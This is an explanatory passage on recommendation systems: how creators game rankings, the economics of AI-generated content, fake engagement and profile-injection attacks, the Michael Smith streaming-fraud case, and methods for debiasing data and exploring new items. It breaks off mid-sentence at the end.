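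Creators seldom know the ranking formula, so they act on their beliefs about it, though they may sometimes ignore those beliefs. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 creators to imagine receiving a hateful comment. They thought replying would help them most with the recommendation algorithm, followed by ignoring the comment and then deleting it. But this belief did not predict what they said they would do. Their choices depended on which response they expected to protect them emotionally and make them look good to their audience.

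Creators probably care less about reach than usual when they respond to a hateful comment, and some may not want to admit that they would exploit one. Even so, the survey is a reason not to infer people's behaviour directly from the ranking's incentives.

### Clickbait and engagement bait

Companies were producing content to suit algorithms before social media feeds dominated the web. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes how Demand Media used software to find search terms with high advertising prices, then paid freelancers $15 to $20 per piece. The company produced more than 4,000 articles and videos a day. In 2011 Google released Panda, an update to its search ranking meant to demote low-quality sites of this kind. It affected about 11.8% of US searches.

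Publishers on Facebook learned that headlines such as "You'll never guess what happened next" attracted clicks, which helped their links spread. In August 2014 Facebook announced that its ranking would consider how long people stayed away after clicking a link, because someone who returns immediately probably didn't find what the headline promised. The ranking would also compare clicks with comments and shares. In 2016 Facebook added a classifier for phrases common in clickbait headlines.

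In December 2017 Facebook began demoting engagement bait, meaning posts that try to gain reach by asking people to like, share, comment, vote or tag a friend. It made exceptions for posts such as appeals to find a missing child. The following month it announced the change that gave comments much more weight, which increased the reward for subtler bait. A post that insults its readers can get thousands of comments without asking for any, so it is harder for a classifier to recognize than one that says "Comment YES if you agree".

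Demotions that target wording are easier to evade than demotions that depend on what people do after clicking. A publisher can replace a forbidden phrase in seconds, but keeping readers on a page usually requires content they want to read. X has a rule against counting predicted replies to posts that push people to reply. This removes the reward for the tactic and leaves the rest of the post's score intact, but the system still has to recognize the tactic.

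### Getting paid for views and replies

Creators can make money from the exposure that ranking gives them. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, cite a projection that sponsored content will provide 59% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4% from platform payments and 8.2% from commissions on sales. Creators would therefore still have a strong financial reason to seek attention even if a platform stopped paying them.

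When platforms do pay, the formula gives creators another target. On YouTube, creators receive 55% of the net advertising revenue from their long videos, according to Zou and Xu, so their income depends on advertisers as well as views. TikTok's US creator fund, launched in 2020, instead divided a fixed $200 million in proportion to views. If everyone's views doubled, nobody would earn more, because each view would be worth half as much, but each creator could still gain by increasing their share of views. TikTok later replaced the fund with a programme for original videos longer than a minute, which gives creators a reason to stretch shorter ideas past that length.

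In 2023, X began giving eligible creators a share of the revenue from ads shown among the replies to their posts. Since late 2024, it has instead based payments on engagement from paying subscribers. Neither formula distinguished grateful replies from angry ones. Replies also count in X's ranking, so provoking an argument could bring a creator both more reach and more income.

### Mass-produced AI content

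Generative AI makes very small payments worth pursuing. Nobody would spend five days making a video to earn $5, but someone who uses AI to make twenty a day could earn $100 a day.

Zou and Xu report that Zou's team used to spend five days on a five-minute animated science video. With an AI model that writes programs to draw the animation, the team can now make three to five a day and check each one, or about twenty if it cares only about how they look. After Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, tutorials for "one-click" explainer videos spread quickly. Zou and Xu base their account of this trend on their own experience because platforms have not published figures.

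In 2025 Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it, or 21%, were AI-generated. One account can't establish the proportion for all users, and a new account has no history to help YouTube choose better videos.

In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos cannot earn money through its partner programme. The rule does not ban AI, and such videos can still attract viewers and sponsors. Other services have directly limited how much people can submit. In 2023 Amazon capped new titles on its self-publishing platform at three per account per day, and a science fiction magazine temporarily closed submissions after receiving more than 500 machine-generated stories in twenty days.

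A large increase in cheaply made videos could also make it harder for a platform to find good ones. Zou and Xu illustrate this with a toy model and invented numbers. The platform shows every new video to 100 trial viewers, then the more successful ones to 500 and finally to 2,500. At first, 5% of new videos are good, but almost all those that reach the last group are. The platform has a fixed number of trial views, so if there are more videos, each gets fewer viewers and luck matters more.

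If mediocre videos increase the total supply tenfold, good videos make up only about 12% of the last group. With a hundredfold increase, they make up about 0.1%.

A flood of mediocre videos would reduce the share of good ones among those that pass the trials, even if the trials stayed equally accurate. Suppose 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones pass. If 50 out of 1,000 videos are good, 45 good ones and 95 mediocre ones pass, so 32% of those that pass are good. If only 50 out of 100,000 are good, the 45 that pass compete with 9,995 mediocre ones.

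Cheap videos do much more harm when producers tune them to the trial. A producer can polish the cover image and the first three seconds, which largely determine whether a trial viewer keeps watching, and neglect the rest. In the toy model, if all the added videos just meet the trial's standard, a threefold increase in supply is enough to reduce good videos to about 7% of the last group. Adding trial viewers wouldn't help, because whether they kept watching would still depend largely on the cover image and those first seconds.

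The model is an illustration, not a forecast. It omits real platforms' ability to use a creator's record, detect near-copies and estimate a video's appeal before showing it to anyone. Good videos lost their majority in the last group after a threefold increase in supply under one set of assumptions, and after a nearly two hundredfold increase under another. Zou and Xu also use the model to argue for their own alternative, in which trusted people select creative work.

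### When every creator adapts

Game theory is useful here because the best choice for one creator depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no creator can gain by changing strategy if the others keep theirs. In a pure equilibrium, each creator settles on one kind of content. In a mixed equilibrium, creators choose at random among several kinds, with fixed probabilities.

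*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Omer Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz, 2018) models creators who each choose one item from a set of possibilities and earn more the more often the system displays it. If the system always shows each user the best available match, there may be no pure equilibrium, meaning that whatever items the creators choose, at least one of them could earn more by switching.

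Suppose two cooks can each make a video about bread, curry or salad for three equally large groups of viewers, whose preferences are:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bread | Curry | Salad |
| B | Curry | Salad | Bread |
| C | Salad | Bread | Curry |

Suppose two cooks compete for three groups of users. Bread beats curry with groups A and C, curry beats salad with A and B, and salad beats bread with B and C. Whatever one cook makes, the other can win two of the three groups by switching, which gives the first cook a reason to switch too. No pair of choices is stable, so the game has no pure equilibrium. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) warns that a ranking without a pure equilibrium might cause harmful fluctuations in what creators publish.

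Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz propose choosing which item to display at random, with better matches more likely to appear, using a rule based on the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in a group. If two items would satisfy a user with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, the rule shows the better one 60% of the time, the other 20% of the time and nothing the remaining 20%. When creators adjust their content one at a time in response to this rule, they eventually stop changing it. However, users sometimes get a worse item or none, which few platforms would accept.

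### Why some creators specialize

Meena Jagadeesan, Nikhil Garg and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, give creators a wider choice. Each creator picks a vector (a list of numbers) that describes both the type and the quality of an item. The system recommends to each user the item whose vector has the highest dot product with the vector of that user's tastes. The creator earns a fixed amount for each user won and pays a production cost equal to the norm (geometric length) of the item's vector raised to a power β. A higher β makes the cost rise more steeply as an item improves.

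Suppose half the audience cares only about how funny a video is and the other half only about how informative it is. A video that scores 1 on both qualities costs 2^(β/2) to make, because its list of scores has a length of √2. Two separate videos, each scoring 1 on one quality, cost 2 in total. The combined video is cheaper when β is 1, at 1.41, but more expensive when β is 3, at 2.83. Specializing becomes cheaper once β exceeds 2, and this threshold rises as the two groups' tastes become more similar.

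Below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same type of content and compete only on quality. Above it, they must spread across different types. Specialized creators can also earn a profit because they compete less directly. In the model, niche creators can therefore appear even if users' tastes don't become narrower. However, the model's recommender has perfect information about those tastes, and creators can win recommendations only by offering what users value.

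### Dividing effort between quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add that possibility. Their creators choose how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as sensational wording, which users dislike. Both raise engagement. A creator earns a fixed amount if the platform recommends the item and the user considers it worth viewing, but pays for the effort either way. In the linear version of the model:

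engagement = quality + tricks

value to user = baseline + quality − tricks/tolerance

cost = quality + γ × tricks

The baseline is what an item is worth with no effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the time a unit of tricks takes divided by the time a unit of quality takes. The table gives the results for a creator with 1.2 hours when the baseline and tolerance are both 1 and γ is 0.1, which means an hour produces either one unit of quality or ten units of tricks.

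| Hours on quality | Hours on tricks | Quality | Tricks | Engagement if viewed | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | −1.1 |

The third row is the creator's best choice. The fourth row would score higher, but users would refuse to view the item. An engagement ranking scores a unit of tricks the same as a unit of quality, so the creator adds tricks until the item is barely worth viewing.

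In the model, no single level of effort can be an equilibrium, because a rival could win by doing slightly more. Creators therefore vary their effort at random. Items with more tricks need more quality to keep users from leaving, so when all users are equally tolerant of tricks, quality and tricks rise together. An example would be a carefully researched documentary with a lurid thumbnail.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data on tweets, measuring tricks by the apparent anger of the tweet's author and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence about quality because likes are a form of engagement, and the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes to tweets of no merit.

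In the model, quality falls when tricks take more time, since creators keep using tricks because their rivals do and have less time left for quality. If γ, the hours needed per unit of tricks, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a creator with 1.2 hours does best by producing about 0.47 units of quality and 1.47 of tricks. If tricks take no time, the best mix is 1.2 units of quality and 2.2 of tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to exploit them.

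But in all three cases the value to the user is zero, because the extra tricks cancel the extra quality. Users would gain more if the platform ranked by quality alone, which would make the first row the best choice. Immorlica and colleagues call this an idealized comparison, since platforms often can't observe quality. They also prove that users can do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking. Random selection gives creators no reason to make an effort, so users get the baseline of 1 instead of almost nothing. This result requires that an item made without effort still has some value and that all users are equally tolerant. When users' tolerance differs, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random selection.

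In the model, ranking by quality can also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, which gives platforms a reason of their own to rank by quality. This can happen when users' tolerance for tricks varies widely, because creators ranked by engagement then each aim at one segment of the audience and invest little in quality. A platform that tested both rankings on the same existing posts would miss the gain, because it comes from posts that creators haven't made yet.

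### Attention as payment

Chen, Li and Preuss ask how a platform funded by advertising should distribute attention if exposure motivates creators. In their model, creators choose how much effort to put in, and the quality of their content is their effort multiplied by their ability. Viewers could use their attention for something else, so an item is worth viewing only if its quality exceeds the value of what they give up.

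A small difference in ability can decide whether a creator gets a large audience or none, which the paper calls an attention cliff. Suppose a video must be worth at least 1 to a viewer to justify watching it, and only 300 people are interested in the topic. The video's value to each of them is the creator's ability multiplied by a tenth of the square root of the audience size, because a larger audience motivates more effort. If all 300 watch, a creator with an ability of 0.58 makes a video worth just over 1 to each of them. With an ability of 0.57, the value stays below 1 even with the full audience, so the platform does best to show the video to nobody.

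The platform also has a reason to show people things they won't enjoy. If the creator's ability is 2, one extra viewer with no interest in the topic motivates enough effort to raise the 300 fans' combined enjoyment by about 1.7, while that viewer loses only 1. Chen, Li and Preuss call such recommendations attention subsidies. The platform may therefore have put an irrelevant video in someone's feed deliberately, to motivate its creator, rather than because it failed to predict what that person would enjoy.

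When the platform in the model can pay creators, it motivates less able creators with exposure alone and gives the most able ones money as well. If advertising becomes more profitable, irrelevant recommendations lose the platform more revenue, so it rewards creators less with exposure and more with money. The model assumes that creators can attract attention only by improving quality, not by using tricks, so its conclusions are too favourable to any platform whose measure of success creators can game.

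### Does ranking change the supply of content?

The experiments by Brady and colleagues show that rewards and examples can teach people what to post, which lends some support to Clementson's argument about the supply of content. It is less clear how much the ranking contributes to this learning.

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* compared seven social media platforms. On all of them, a user's lower-quality news posts got more engagement on average than the same user's higher-quality ones, even where there was no ranking algorithm. So users who learn from likes could learn to post worse news even on a purely chronological platform. Engagement-based ranking probably strengthens this effect, but the comparison does not measure by how much.

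The political scientist Kevin Munger also thinks the effect on producers matters most, but he attributes it to audiences. In his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, he argues that social media companies want people to believe in the power of their algorithms because that belief helps the companies sell advertising. If he is right about audiences, switching to chronological feeds would change creators' behaviour less than Clementson's argument suggests.

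Clementson describes ranking as a selection environment, and selection can change the supply of content even if no creator learns anything. Suppose calm and angry creators start with equally large audiences and never change their style. If the ranking helps the angry creators' audiences grow by 3% a month and the calm creators' by 1%, the angry creators will have about three quarters of the total audience after five years. A study like Brady and colleagues', which looks for changes in how individuals post, would find none. A study that counted only posts would also miss the change, unless the calm creators stopped posting.

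## How is engagement faked, and can platforms stop it?

Creators who tailor posts to the ranking system still need real people to react to them, while those who fake engagement supply the early reactions themselves. The real engagement that follows can hide the fake reactions.

Suppose a platform shows each new video to 1,000 trial viewers and promotes it if at least 8% like it. A mediocre video gets 50 likes, or 5%, and fails. If its maker adds 40 fake accounts that watch and like it, the video has 90 likes from 1,040 viewers, or 8.7%, and passes. The platform then shows it to another 50,000 people, and 5% of them like it, which adds 2,500 real likes. The fake likes are now only 1.5% of the total, and the overall like rate is back to 5.1%. The platform may then stop promoting the video, but the 50,000 people have already seen it.

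Fake likes can also lead directly to real ones. De Pasquale and colleagues list conformity bias, in which people's reactions partly follow what others seem to think, among the distortions in platforms' data. Some of the 50,000 viewers might like the video because it already had 90 likes.

Fake engagement can come from bots or from click farms, which pay people to click. In an engagement-trading group, real users agree to like one another's posts. Their accounts have ordinary histories, so no single like looks false, and the group can be detected only by the repeated pattern of mutual likes. On shopping sites, sellers can post fake reviews that praise their own products or attack a rival's.

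### Fake ratings and fake profiles

Fake ratings most easily distort the averages of new and obscure items, which have few genuine ratings. If a product has 20 genuine ratings that average 3.0, ten fake ratings of 5 raise the average to (60 + 50) / 30 = 3.67. If it has 2,000 with the same average, the ten fake ratings raise it only to 3.01.

In a personalized system, fake ratings can change what someone sees without visibly changing the average. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Suppose a film has 1,000 genuine ratings that average 3.0. To predict one viewer's rating, the system averages the ratings of the 20 people most similar to her, which also comes to 3.0. Someone then creates ten profiles that imitate her tastes and gives the film five stars from each. The public average rises to 3.02, which the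 site still displays as 3.0. But if the fake profiles replace ten of her 20 closest matches, her predicted rating rises to 4.0. The film moves up her recommendations, while people with different tastes see no change.

This method is called profile injection. It is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that a model learns something false. Recommenders that represent users and items as lists of numbers are also vulnerable, because they calculate an item's numbers partly from who engaged with it.

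The effect of fake profiles depends on how many the attacker controls relative to the number of genuine users with similar tastes, and on how much the attacker knows about those tastes. Researchers can measure this effect by adding fake profiles to a stored dataset and retraining a recommender on it. This test can overstate the danger if it leaves out a live platform's fraud detection and the genuine ratings that keep arriving.

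### The Michael Smith case

Music streaming offers a more direct reward, because services pay for plays. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, had bots play his songs and collected the royalties, so he didn't need a recommender to promote the songs. The trade publication Music Business Worldwide calls his case the highest-profile criminal prosecution for streaming fraud in the world.

Streaming services generally set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it in proportion to plays. Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 200 million genuine plays, so each play earns half a cent. If bots add 2 million plays, the bots' owner receives about $9,900 and everyone else's income falls by about 1%.

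*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment, describes a scheme to earn money by having bots play songs. It ran from about 2017 to 2024 and at times used as many as 10,000 bot accounts. In an October 2017 email, Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

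Smith's main difficulty was a shortage of songs. A billion plays of one song would attract attention, but they would be harder to notice if spread over tens of thousands. In October 2018 he wrote to two partners that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He had begun working that year with the head of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of songs. Smith gave them randomly generated titles and invented artists, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball" respectively.

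The bots played these tracks 80.9 million times in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that would be only about 13 plays per song per day.

Companies in the industry suspected Smith long before they stopped him. According to the US Department of Justice, a distributor warned him about one song in March 2018, and in October it planned to remove all his releases. A streaming service found fraud in March 2019. Smith denied everything each time. In June 2019 he told his partners that the fake plays were earning about $110,000 a month. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that distributes some of the royalties, halted his payments in spring 2023. His representatives replied that he had written the songs himself.

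Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment alleged that he obtained more than $10 million. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

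Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time, arguing in part that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. In the example of the $1 million pool, a musician with 100,000 plays would lose about $5, too little to notice, but these small losses across all musicians add up to everything the fraudster gains.

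The case produced the first US conviction for streaming fraud, but in March 2024 a Danish court had already sentenced a man to 18 months for using bots to inflate plays of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

### How many plays are fake?

Apple Music withheld about $17 million in payments for two billion fraudulent plays in 2025, according to Ross (2026) in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*. The music distributor RouteNote puts fraud at less than 0.5% of listening on the service. These figures can include only the fraud that Apple detected, and they cover all music, including music not made by AI.

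The French streaming service Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, but Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. The share varied by month, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*, so 85% is a peak, not the year's average. Even at that peak, fraudulent plays of AI tracks would make up no more than about 2.6% of all plays.

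Deezer's policy probably raises the fraudulent share of plays on AI tracks. Since 2025, Deezer has left these tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces genuine plays but doesn't stop bots. If a group of tracks has 100 genuine plays and 100 fake ones, half are fraudulent. If removing the tracks from recommendations cuts genuine plays to 20, the fraudulent share rises to 83% with no extra fake plays. The company also sells its AI-detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

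### Detecting fakes without punishing honest users

Anomaly detection looks for behaviour that real people rarely show. Even playing around the clock, one of Smith's accounts would have had only about 2.3 minutes per song to play 636 songs a day. Spreading plays across many songs made each song look normal but didn't make the accounts look any more human. A platform is therefore more likely to detect such a scheme if it checks accounts as well as songs.

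Honest users greatly outnumber fakes, so even a small error rate in detecting fake accounts can harm many people. Suppose 10,000 of a service's million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of honest accounts. Suspending every flagged account would remove 9,500 fake accounts and 9,900 honest ones.

Deezer says it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). That figure measures how well it detects AI tracks, not fake plays, and doesn't show how often it flags human-made music by mistake. If Deezer also received 90,000 human-made tracks a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would exclude 90 human-made tracks a day from its recommendations.

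Even a perfect detector of AI-generated music would be a poor way to detect fraud. Smith's bots played human-made music before he turned to AI, and some AI tracks have genuine listeners. According to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A single track was enough to be counted, and many of these people may not have known that AI made it, but they had chosen to keep it. Leaving all such music out of recommendations therefore also hides tracks that people might like.

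Deezer has also announced plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or have gone unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). The rule about unplayed music creates a feedback loop for AI tracks, because fewer people will discover, and so play, a track that the service never recommends.

A platform can give suspicious accounts less influence instead of removing them. In the product example, if the ten fake fives each count for a fifth of a normal rating, the average falls from 3.67 to 70/22, or 3.18. Unlike suspension, this doesn't require the platform to be certain that an account is fake. But new customers can look much like fake accounts, because neither group has much history. If the seller had improved the product and those ten fives came from honest new buyers, the same weighting would hide most of the improvement.

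A cap limits the influence of every account, trusted or not. If a streaming service counted at most 200 plays per account per day, each of Smith's accounts would have lost more than two thirds of its income. A shop that plays music all day could also exceed the cap, and the musicians it plays would lose some pay.

### Making fraud unprofitable

Even with that cap, a bot could still earn $1 a day at half a cent per play, or $30 a month. At 636 plays a day, it could earn about $95 a month. If a subscription costs $10 a month, the bot makes a profit in both cases because a pooled system lets one account direct far more money than it pays in.

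A service could instead divide each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber plays. If it keeps $3 of a $10 fee, a bot's owner pays $10 and gets back at most $7, however many songs the bot plays. The change would also shift money from honest musicians whose fans listen all day to those whose fans listen less. A fan who plays 2,000 songs a month would bring musicians about a third of a cent per play, while one who plays 100 would bring them 7 cents. The rule also wouldn't stop people who buy plays to look popular, since they are willing to lose money on each account.

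Fines are another way to reduce the expected profit. Apple Music's penalty started at 5% of the value of the fraud and was capped at 25%. It now starts at 10% and is capped at 50%, on top of the lost royalties, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. Suppose fake plays would earn $1 million and the service detects them with probability p. If it only withholds the money, faking them has a positive expected return unless detection is certain, ignoring the cost of the accounts. With a 50% fine, the expected return is:

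(1 − p) × $1 million − p × $0.5 million

This falls below zero once p exceeds two thirds. Under the old maximum of 25%, p had to exceed 80%. The calculation assumes that the fraudster can't avoid paying the fine.

Fines can also penalize musicians who didn't intend to cheat. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, warns that companies promote bot plays as a valid way for musicians to build their brand. A musician who believes them may pay for fraud without knowing it. But services can't automatically accept that excuse, because Smith also blamed promotion companies when a streaming service accused him.

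### When real users coordinate

Real people sometimes engage with posts or products to change what others see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Some campaigners, for example, ask readers on TikTok to engage with books by marginalized authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these books. Such campaigns may be hard for a fraud detector to distinguish from engagement-trading groups.

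Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to study when a campaign of this kind improves recommendations. Their recommender can't learn everyone's opinion of everything, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings, as measured by their singular values. If n people each give the same rating r to one book and rate nothing else, the resulting pattern has a singular value of r√n.

Suppose 100 mainstream readers rate a bestseller 5, and ten other readers rate a niche novel 5. The two patterns have strengths of 50 and 15.8. If the recommender discards patterns weaker than 20, it misses the smaller group's taste and offers them the bestseller. Suppose 50 of the mainstream readers also rate the niche novel 3. The weaker pattern's strength rises to 20.7, so the recommender keeps both patterns. It then offers the ten readers the novel they want and still offers everyone else the bestseller.

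The boost can be too small or too large. If the 50 readers rated the novel 2.5, the weaker pattern would stay below the threshold. If they rated it above 5, the recommender would start offering it to them instead of the bestseller they prefer. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a suitable rating, but it requires participants to share information about their preferences. They must also care at least a little about the smaller group, since they gain nothing themselves.

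The researchers tested the idea with data from the book site Goodreads, using a language model trained to recommend young-adult books. They altered the data so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with older books by one, three or seven of the niche authors. Recommendations for readers who liked the niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and the researchers did not test the method on a live platform.

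Unlike a typical data-poisoning attack, this campaign promotes books that the readers who receive the recommendations want. A publisher with enough fake accounts could also strengthen a pattern to sell those readers a book they would dislike. A platform can't tell the two apart just by checking whether the accounts belong to real people, because real people can also promote a bad book or attack a good one. It would also have to find out whether readers want the recommendations they receive.

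In the model, even a platform that cares only about engagement benefits from a successful campaign, because participants engage more than they otherwise would. By the same measure, it would also benefit from bots, as long as advertisers and users didn't notice.

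## How can a recommender correct for data that it shaped itself?

Even if a platform removed every fake click, its data would still be skewed, because people can react only to what the recommender shows them. Engineers can reduce this skew while keeping engagement as the goal, either by adjusting the data they already have or by changing what the system shows.

### Weighting each reaction

Inverse propensity weighting adjusts existing data. It divides each recorded reaction by its propensity, the probability that the system would show that item to that person:

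estimated click rate = (1 ÷ opportunities) × Σ (click ÷ probability of showing the item)

Suppose a system has 100 opportunities to recommend something. It shows item A 90 times and gets 9 clicks, and shows item B 10 times and gets 2. A has more clicks, but it was also shown more often. Weighting corrects for this by dividing each click by the share of opportunities in which the item was shown. Each click on A then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each click on B counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The weighted totals are 10 for A and 20 for B, so the estimated click rates over 100 opportunities are 0.10 and 0.20.

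Dividing clicks by showings would give the same answer here, but not if the system shows an item mostly to people who like it. Suppose 100 jazz fans would each click on a song with probability 0.5 and 100 other listeners with probability 0.1, an average of 30%. The system shows the song to 90 fans and 10 others and gets 46 clicks, a click rate of 46%. Weighting counts the fans' 45 clicks as 50 and the other click as 10, which gives 60 clicks from 200 listeners, the correct 30%.

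*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) adapted such weights to recommender systems from surveys and medical research, where statisticians already used them. One of its tests simulated a film site where people rarely rated films they disliked. One model mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and a second model mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first model and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the recorded ratings, without weights, gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse model looked better. With weights, the averages matched the true errors.

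The researchers also trained a model on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, then tested it on randomly selected songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On data from a simulated coat shop, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The larger gain on the Yahoo data may be partly due to a small sample of random ratings, which the researchers used to estimate propensities for Yahoo but not for the coat shop.

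### When exposure is rare or unknown

Large weights amplify random variation in clicks. If item B's true click rate were 0.10, the same as A's, it would still get two or more clicks from ten showings about 26% of the time. The problem grows as exposure becomes rarer. Suppose the system shows an item with probability 0.001 at each of 10,000 opportunities, and people who see it click 10% of the time. In about 37% of such trials, the item will get no clicks and its estimated click rate will be zero, while two clicks would give an estimate of 0.20. Weighting can't estimate the click rate of an item the system never shows, because there is no data to weight.

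Researchers can make the estimates steadier in several ways. Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of opportunities. If B appeared 15 times and got 3 clicks, the basic formula would give 0.30, but the self-normalized one would still give 0.20. Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 5, B's original two clicks would give an estimate of 0.10, which is less sensitive to luck but probably too low.

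Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction for every opportunity and uses weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model predicts a click rate of 0.15 for B, it predicts 15 clicks from 100 opportunities and 1.5 from the ten showings. The ten showings produced 2 clicks, half a click more than predicted. With a weight of 10, that half click adds 5 to the predicted 15, so the estimate is (15 + 5)/100 = 0.20. When the model's errors are small, large weights affect the estimate less. Schnabel and colleagues named clipping and doubly robust estimation as promising next steps.

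All these methods need the propensities. A platform knows them if it chooses items at random with recorded probabilities. It has to estimate them if its ranking involves no chance, or if people also find items through friends and searches. Assuming a propensity of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.2 doubles the estimated click rate. In simulations, Schnabel and colleagues found that even poor propensity estimates worked better than ignoring the bias. *Cross-Dataset Propensity Estimation for Debiasing Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using a second, simpler dataset to help estimate propensities.

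Reweighting can't create data that the platform never collected. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) conclude from their work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that reweighting isn't enough when a ranking system scores new content far too low and so rarely shows it.

### Exploration in live systems

Exploration fills gaps in the data by showing people items whose appeal is uncertain. In theoretical models, it can slow or speed up the narrowing of tastes. Google has also tested it on real users. An ordinary A/B test tends to detect the drawbacks of exploration but miss its benefits, because both groups choose from the same catalogue. If exploration helps a new video become popular, the control group sees it too. Google's researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users could see only their own 5% of the videos.

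Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used this design on a short-video platform with billions of users. For one group, they reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. They counted the positive interactions each video received after it was no longer eligible for those slots. In the exploration group, 58.5% more videos reached 1,000 such interactions within a week, and 53.8% more reached 10 million within three months. Some of this success probably came at the expense of other videos, though, because viewers' time is limited.

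To find out whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The more videos they hid, the more the number of satisfied daily users fell, as estimated with a model that predicts survey answers. This doesn't prove that adding videos would help equally, and the researchers note that the benefit may level off.

Two other experiments tested exploration more directly. In one, the system replaced each video's score with a random draw from a range of plausible scores, which was wider when the model was less certain. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied users rose compared with the normal ranking, and people interacted positively with 1.25% more topics. In the other, the researchers trained one model on data from an exploring system and another on ordinary logs, then used both without exploration. The model trained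 on exploration data satisfied users more, and its lead grew over three months. This is good evidence that exploration improves the data, since both models ranked videos in the same way.

Exploration can reduce time on a platform only slightly in the short term. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) spent a month reserving one slot on a large Google platform for new and little-seen videos. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 2.52%, and time spent on small creators' videos rose by 5.5%. Total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, or about four seconds per hour. Creators in the exploration group also uploaded more videos.

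Better targeting can further reduce the downsides of exploration. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) added a filter that withholds a new video from people who are unlikely to be its audience. For example, if 40 of a video's first 100 viewers were satisfied, its estimated satisfaction rate is about 40%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The filter withholds the video from anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is more than two standard deviations lower, here below 30%. In a live test, the system used 20% fewer exploratory showings, but the main recommender could use 10% more videos.

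*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how to divide exploratory showings among new items. The system predicts how many showings an item needs before the main recommender will start recommending it. It gives fewer showings to items that will succeed easily and the maximum to borderline items. Google has deployed the system, but the paper gives no figures for its effect on users.

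Pinterest combines exploration with changes to its prediction models. During training, its engineers randomly hide items' past engagement figures so that the model learns to judge the content itself. One of the exploration methods adds a bonus to an item's score:

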